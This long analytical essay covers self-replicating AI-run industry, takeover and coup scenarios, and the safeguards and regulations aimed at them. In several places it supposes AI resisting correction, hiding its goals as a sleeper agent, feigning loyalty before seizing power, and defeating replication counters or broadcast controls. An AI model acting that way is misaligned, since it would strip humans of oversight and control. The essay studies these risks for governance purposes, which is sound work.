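The kind of work matters as well as the number of workers. A hundred technicians could stop an industry by walking out if no one else understood its chip-making machine. Even a hundred thousand people who carry boxes would have much less power if AI could tell anyone how to do the job through an earpiece. Cotra and Lee both expect AI to be able to direct people this way before robots can replace them, and Lee puts the gap at a decade or more. During that time, production would still need people for physical work, but individual workers would be easier to replace. Lee hopes people would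 refuse to work this way.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next few years:

- how good robot hands get, and whether anyone could build an excellent one for $100 million
- how many humanoids companies make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair
- whether general-purpose robots get better at coping with small changes around them, as Google DeepMind's have begun to do
- how much of the work at TSMC, in power plants and in the rest of the supply chain still needs people

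Lee treats humanoids as the most important sign. If robotics advances but few humanoids are sold, he would conclude that people still have an essential role. If their number rises rapidly even though they are "not amazing", he would take that as a sign that he was wrong. By that test he should already be a little worried, because humanoid shipments have been doubling about every eight months. But few of these robots work in factories, so the shipment count exaggerates how much human work they have replaced.

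The number of people that AI production still needs would be a better measure, but Cotra says nobody has yet worked it out in detail. Coefficient Giving has invited researchers to apply for funding to study related questions, including how people could keep AI dependent on them.

### If AI systems take control

AI systems with goals of their own might resist people who tried to correct them. Cotra's milestone is most relevant to the worst case, in which AI kills everyone, because AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its power supply.

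Coefficient Giving goes further, attributing to Cotra the view that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover. But in her January post, she writes that AI might take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical jobs, which it could get them to do by deceiving or threatening them. Human rulers have held power this way for centuries. So dependence on human labour makes it irrational for AI to kill everyone, but it doesn't guarantee that people stay in charge.

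A self-expanding industry would make an AI takeover harder to reverse. As long as AI depends on people, they can at least try to organise a strike or sabotage. If AI could replace its own robots and power plants, people would have to destroy machines faster than AI could rebuild them.

### If a small group takes control

A few people could use obedient AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into the company's AI. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack other people's military robots.

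AI systems could also pass a secret loyalty on to their successors. If AI did most of the work of building the next AI, a company's chief executive could order it to make its successor secretly loyal, and that system could do the same to the one after it. Eventually the hidden loyalty might reach military robots that had passed every safety test. Davidson and colleagues don't claim that anyone has done this, but point out that researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them.

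None of this requires machines to run mines or chip plants. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Automated industry would matter more after a coup, because machines could do the work of strikers and even replace the supporters who had helped the new rulers. Those rulers might need almost nobody's cooperation, unlike the leaders of the Kapp Putsch, which failed within days because it needed thousands of people to cooperate.

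The coup's leaders might also be mistaken about who was in control. If their AI had only pretended to be loyal, it could let the coup succeed and then take power itself.

Power could also become concentrated in one country. Binder argues that a country with automated industry would outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, even if it had few people. He calculates that a two-year head start would let it produce four times as much as a rival. This holds once output doubles every year, but he expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years. If it took four years, as he calculates for electricity, a two-year head start would let the leader produce only about 1.4 times as much as its rival. The rival would therefore have some time to respond before the gap became very large.

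In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss a related worry that authoritarian states might lose the race to develop the best AI but win the race to build industry. Such a state could hold down consumption to invest more, and clear land for factories without much regard for the people living there. But central planning has also wasted a great deal of investment, so this advantage is far from certain.

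### If influence drains away

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people influence them in two ways. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being needed, because a company can't function without workers or a state without taxpayers and soldiers. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

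Both kinds of control would weaken as AI takes over the work. People without wages have less to spend, and governments have less reason to listen to them. Losing control in one area would lead to losing it in another, since rich companies can influence laws in ways that make them richer. Each step could seem sensible at the time. A company might replace its staff because its competitors have done so, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because the AI is faster.

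Kulveit and colleagues also discuss the "production web", an idea from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies trade mostly with one another and a shrinking share of what they make is for people. This comes closest to self-replicating industry, with machines as both customers and workforce. It could keep growing even if people had little money to spend, which would remove one of the limits that slowed RepRap.

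People might still get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people consume 80. If output rises to 1,600 and people consume 160, they have twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 80 to 10 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people would struggle to meet even their basic needs. Binder thinks everyone could have the living standard of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. Even then, people would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

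*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This test is useful because depending on machines is not enough to meet it. People who let AI run their country's factories would not be disempowered if they could still vote to close them and had police who would enforce the vote.

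Others think the gradual story leaves out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that would make matters worse but none that would slow the process down. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening, form movements and fight over it, and might even react before the technology arrived. Customers who merely expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and Jedlička thinks expectations about AI could have similarly large effects.

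He is right that a society is unlikely to become powerless without a struggle. But he doesn't show that the resistance would win, which depends partly on when it happens. A general strike is a serious threat while most production needs workers, but it would lose its force if machines could do everything. Resistance therefore makes a gradual loss of power less likely mainly if it comes early.

### Two automated plants

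Most of these dangers come from automation in general, so it isn't obvious what self-replication adds. Imagine two plants that make tractors, each with 1,000 robots and no staff. A fifth of the robots wear out every year. One plant buys all its new robots from another company. The other also builds robots, one a year for every two it has, and buys only the chips for them.

Neither plant has workers who could strike, so the loss of that check comes entirely from automation. The difference between them shows up when a supplier refuses to sell. This is how many robots each would have after ten years, assuming that neither keeps a stock of parts:

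| What suppliers do | Plant that buys robots | Plant that builds robots |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps selling | As many as the robot maker will sell it | About 13,800 |
| The robot maker refuses | 107 | About 13,800 |
| The chip makers refuse | 107 | 107 |

The robot maker can slowly shut down the first plant by refusing to sell it robots, but it can't do this to the second, which grows by 30 percent a year without needing anyone to agree to sell it more. At that rate, if an attack destroyed half of the second plant's robots, it could replace them in under three years. Its growth would also be harder to track, because there would be no robot sales to record, though its purchases of chips and electricity would still show up in sellers' accounts.

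But the chip makers can stop both plants. The second no longer needs one of its suppliers, but it still depends completely on the chip makers. Closure, the ability of a plant to make all its own parts, therefore matters more for control than replication itself. A plant that copied its robots but had to buy their chips would be easier to stop than one that built no robots but could make every part needed to repair those it had.

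Replication mainly lets someone turn a few machines into many quickly and replace losses more easily. Once production no longer needs any outside suppliers, replication becomes dangerous in a way that ordinary automation is not.

### Owners, courts and chip makers

Every factory in 2026, however automated, has an owner, an address and a power line. If it operates illegally, a court can order it to close and the police can cut off its electricity. This is a strong objection to the idea that automation makes industry uncontrollable.

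How long the law keeps humans in control depends on who enforces it. A court order works because officials carry it out. If robots did the policing, it would work only if they obeyed the court. Owners could also lose control in practice. A shareholder who can't follow what an AI manager is doing, and whose rivals all use the same kind of manager, may approve whatever it recommends. The shareholder would still have the legal right to overrule the manager but would have trouble knowing when to do so. In a coup, the owner or head of state may be the one trying to seize power.

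A government or alliance that controlled the supply of advanced chips could also limit how many AI systems and robots anyone else could build. Coefficient Giving asks which components only one supplier makes and how hard they would be to copy. Chips are the clearest example for now, and precision gearboxes could be another.

These suppliers can restrain their customers, but they aren't necessarily accountable to the public. A government that controls its own chip plants can withhold chips from other countries, but this doesn't limit its own power. A refusal to sell also works slowly, because the chips already installed keep running for years. Each time a supplier uses its power, its customers have more reason to find a substitute, so that power is greatest in the early years, before anyone has developed one.

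Slow progress in robotics would give people more time. Lee notes that ten years ago, software from the self-driving car company Waymo handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take. A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day with 99 percent reliability would fail ten times a day, so it would need someone nearby. At 99.99 percent, it would fail once every ten days and could work for long periods without anyone there.

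However, the delay may not last. Coefficient Giving cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for handling objects are trained with only about 1 percent as much computing power as the leading AI models in other fields. They seem to lack data, and each robot a company puts to work can collect more. Binder accepts that AI will take time to spread through industry but thinks a few years make little difference when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few extra years could matter a great deal to a government that has to prepare for one.

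### Harm without a closed loop

Self-replication is a poor test of danger mainly because much of the harm could come before machines can replicate themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes a powerful AI that has no body but could use a computer to give people instructions, order materials, and operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in how people see this technology, but none of these actions requires new hardware.

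Coefficient Giving likewise thinks that a robot force far smaller than an army could be catastrophic if it could assassinate leaders or run a biological laboratory. It also notes that some people who have come to believe an AI system is conscious already do what they think it wants. An AI that can persuade or pay people to act for it can get physical tasks done without robots.

A pathogen spreads without a factory, and a coup can be over in days. Neither needs an industry that supplies its own chips, so someone who watched only for robots building robots could miss both. The number of people AI needs is a good guide to how long it could last without us, but a poor guide to the damage AI could do while it still needs us.

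## Rules and safeguards for self-replicating systems

Engineers can build limits into a self-replicating machine, and governments or companies can set rules for the people who build it. Most of these limits exist only in designs, and most of the rules are voluntary. The newer rules deal with software.

### Safeguards inside the machine

One safeguard is for people to control the supply of a "vitamin", a part or material that the machine needs but cannot make. Alex Ellery of Carleton University in Canada is developing a replicating machine for the Moon. His team has 3D printed an electric motor, which RepRap's owners had to buy, but the machine also needs table salt (sodium chloride), which is scarce on the Moon. *Life without organic molecules* explains that people could stop replication by sending no more salt from Earth. *To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) adds a second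 supply that people could cut off: tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroids, held in a central store at the lunar south pole. Cutting off either supply would stop replication only after the machines had used up their stocks.

A machine can also depend on people for instructions. In the broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the plans and sends each machine instructions as it works. Freitas and Merkle compare the machines to the ribosomes in a cell, which build proteins from messages sent by the nucleus. If the signal stops, the machine stops. An ordinary remote off switch is less safe, because it works only if a message gets through. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle quote, automatic factories keep producing after a war because nobody can get a message to them that the war is over. The factory network has no overall size limit, although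 each factory stays within its own territory.

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that get shorter each time a cell divides. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he explained that the machine's memory would begin with a tail of blank cells. The copier would always skip the first cell, so each generation would have one fewer blank. Once the tail was gone, the next copy would lose some of its instructions.

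Limiting generations doesn't by itself limit the population. If a parent's own tail stays the same length, it can go on making first-generation copies for as long as it runs. In this table, every machine makes one copy per round until it reaches its limit:

| Rounds of copying | No limit | Three generations of copies | Three generations, three copies per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 26 | 22 |
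| 10 | 1,024 | 176 | 40 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 | 40 |

The number of machines stops growing only in the last column, and the 40 machines there match one of NASA's plans for lunar factories. The number of generations also has to be small. A limit of 50, about the number of times a human cell can divide, would still let one machine become about a million billion if the total doubled each generation. *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982), a NASA memorandum, assigned the counting to a controller for the whole field of factories. The controller would stop growth at the planned capacity and reprogram any factory with copying errors.

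Ellery concludes that a machine's counter could fail in a similar way to the telomeres in cancer cells. In 85 to 90 percent of human tumours, an enzyme called telomerase rebuilds the telomeres, which lets the cells keep dividing. A machine that began to restore its tail would soon have more descendants than the others.

Designers try to stop a self-replicating machine's blueprint from changing when it is copied. Freitas and Merkle note that this is the opposite of von Neumann's aim, since he wanted machines that could evolve to do more complicated things. One method is error correction, which stores extra bits so that the machine can find and repair copying mistakes. Another is to encrypt the blueprint so that one wrong bit scrambles it, leaving the new machine unable to build anything. The description of NASA's lunar factory would have taken 272 billion bits. If one bit in a trillion were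 copied wrongly, about 24 percent of copies would contain an error. Encryption alone would make those copies useless, so it makes sense to repair errors first and use encryption to catch the rest.

Neither method checks the machine's body. Chris Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, points out that a badly built robot arm might tend to build arms with the same fault, even from a perfect blueprint. To catch this, someone would have to measure the finished machines against a standard the machines had not made.

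### If an AI can redesign the machine

These safeguards work best against accidents. An AI system able to redesign the machine could add blank cells to the counter's tail. Encryption would stop random errors, but an AI with the key could write and encrypt a new blueprint.

Broadcast control protects people only if humans run the transmitter. If an AI ran it, every machine would obey the AI, so the safeguard would make a takeover easier. A fleet of humanoid robots that gets its software from one company has the same weakness.

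Ellery and Eiben try to keep the machines from becoming so capable. Their neural networks would have fixed weights, so the machines couldn't learn. The machines could receive messages but not send any to one another, so they couldn't pool their computing power. These limits restrict the AI inside the machines, but not a more capable AI that sends them instructions.

A vitamin part would probably be the longest-lasting safeguard, because better software can't supply a missing material. But an AI might find a process that needs no salt, or get salt by digging through far more soil, as the lunar factory could have done for copper. Chips would be a better safeguard than salt, since they are hard to replace and making them takes a whole industry. An AI could still deceive, pay or threaten the supplier.

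### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute began work on rules for self-replicating machines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. It published a draft in 2000, after Joy's essay had made grey goo a public issue. The main rule, as reproduced by Freitas and Merkle, who helped to write the guidelines, is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the guidelines, developers should also encrypt the machines' instructions, keep records that let others trace every replicating system, and build in safeguards such as vitamin parts or an expiry date.

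Version 4 of the Foresight Institute's guidelines followed Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 argument that factories don't need free-living replicators. The institute asks developers to avoid self-replicating systems except in approved and controlled circumstances. It asks governments to limit the technology, where possible, to developers who accept the guidelines, and to encourage insurance discounts for those developers. Professionals, companies and governments score themselves from 0 to 5 on each point, and the guidelines set no penalty for a low score.

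The guidelines had little force. One company, Zyvex, endorsed their principles in 2000, but two of its scientists had helped to write them. Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious". Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admits that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation made the guidelines hard for industry to accept. Foresight modelled them on the US National Institutes of Health's rules on genetic engineering, which privately funded researchers followed voluntarily. But the NIH could withhold grants from institutions that broke its rules, and Foresight had no such power.

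The guidelines came closest to influencing law in 2003, when the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines, among other things, needed safety standards. The final law asked only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, a different subject, was feasible.

### Red lines for AI

Later texts deal with AI instead of nanomachines. One of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, drawn up at Asilomar in California in 2017, requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It doesn't forbid such systems, and it doesn't specify the measures or who should impose them. Because it covers only systems "designed" to do this, it also leaves out any that learn to copy themselves without anyone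 intending it. A California resolution introduced in 2023 (reproduced on LegiScan) quotes the principles, but a resolution of this kind creates no duties for developers.

Chinese and Western scientists proposed a stricter rule at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI must not be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve this and help with it. The statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

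The rule applies to agents that make exact copies of themselves and to AI that builds new AI systems of similar or greater ability. It forbids the ability itself, whereas the World Economic Forum (2025) would forbid only unauthorised self-replication. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so a company couldn't comply just by approving a fully automated process. Palisade's agents, which broke into other computers, came much closer to breaking the rule than the agents in the Fudan tests, which had human help.

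Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists welcomed the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but it has no legal force. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice that year, proposed enforcing the red lines by requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross them. Countries could deny market access to developers who failed to meet global standards.

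In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call did not specify the lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out, but many of its signatories had also signed an earlier statement calling for a ban on autonomous replication. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas in which participants in later discussions wanted red lines, including loss of control and AI that runs critical infrastructure by itself. The specific proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

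### Laws and company policies

The European Union's binding AI Act lists, in its introductory text, models copying themselves or training other models among the risks that need attention. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce such "systemic" risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Developers who follow it must always assess the risk of loss of control and should consider whether a model can self-replicate, but neither the code nor the Act bans models that can.

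California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. One such risk is that a model escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. An unauthorised copy that harmed nobody might fall outside the law. New York has passed a similar act.

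Both the EU and California use the amount of computing that went into training to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's line is 10²⁶. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text. A model with 30 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

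6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a quarter of the EU's threshold and less than a thirtieth of California's. Anthropic's October 2026 warning was about models of this size or smaller, because they can run on cheap devices. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but the thresholds do not cover the models that could spread most easily.

In 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published an AI safety framework warning that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to take control from people. A second version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions guide companies and regulators but are not laws.

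Some developers set their own limits and later changed them. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented computers. The company dropped that threshold in the February 2025 version. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a more general check on what its models could do alone. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but listed autonomous replication only as a subject for further study. A threshold is a weak promise if the company can remove it as its models approach it, even if the company has good technical reasons for doing so.

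### Does any rule cover robots that build robots?

None of these texts limits the use of robots to build robots. The Asilomar principle comes closest, because it covers AI systems that could multiply rapidly, as an AI-run robot industry could. The Beijing rule would cover an AI that copied its own software into new robots without human approval, but not the manufacture of the robots' bodies. The Foresight guidelines define a self-replicating machine as one that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like it, so the definition excludes the humanoids that carry boxes in Liuzhou, which contain neither.

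General machine safety rules apply to robot factories. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, for example, sets requirements to prevent machines from injuring people, but a robot that meets them can still be part of an industry that no longer needs workers.

A ban on robots that help to build robots would be far too broad. It would outlaw what Fanuc has done since 2001, yet still allow a plant that made all its own spare parts but no new robots. A better rule would limit closure, the ability of a system to make everything it needs to copy itself. For instance, it could require robot makers to keep buying their chips from an independent supplier. Most already buy their chips, so the rule would cost them nothing today. It would begin to matter when a company could do without the supplier, which is also when people would need the safeguard.

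### What regulators could monitor

To enforce such a rule, regulators would need to know who could build robots without outside help. They could use gearbox sales to help identify large plants. On Epoch AI's figures, a typical humanoid has 22 precision gearboxes, so a plant making 10,000 humanoids a year would need 220,000. That is about 2 percent of the world's output of two of the three main types, enough for gearbox manufacturers to notice. A plant making 100 a year would need only 2,200 and could easily hide them among orders for other machines. Regulators also couldn't use gearbox sales to detect a company that had learned to make its own.

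Chips are easier to track because few plants can make the most advanced ones. However, the same chips have many uses, so a sale shows how much computing power a buyer has but not how they will use it.

Factory permits could fill some of the gap. A large plant needs land, a building and a power connection, so officials usually know about it before it opens. They could require the owner to report how many hours of human work go into each robot, which parts come from outside, and how long production could continue if deliveries stopped. Freitas and Merkle also distinguish replicators partly by the extent of human control. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do alone, so even the number of human hours per robot would be new information to the public. Regulators would also have to look at groups of companies, because a network of specialised plants could become self-sufficient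 even if no single plant did.

### Would a ban move production elsewhere?

The Foresight Institute argued that a ban obeyed by 99.99 percent of developers could leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. Jacobstein adds that strict rules could drive research underground and weaken the countries that followed them. He notes that the treaty against biological weapons was violated on a massive scale from the start. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked somewhat better, he says, partly because the raw materials are scarce, but mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is available everywhere.

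For now, robot factories are closer to the nuclear case, because most countries willing to host banned factories would still have to import advanced chips and precision gearboxes. The objection would get stronger if more countries learned to make both.

The Venice statement's penalty, loss of market access, could also work against a company that moved its factory abroad but wanted to sell its robots at home. It would have little effect on a government that built robots for its own army.
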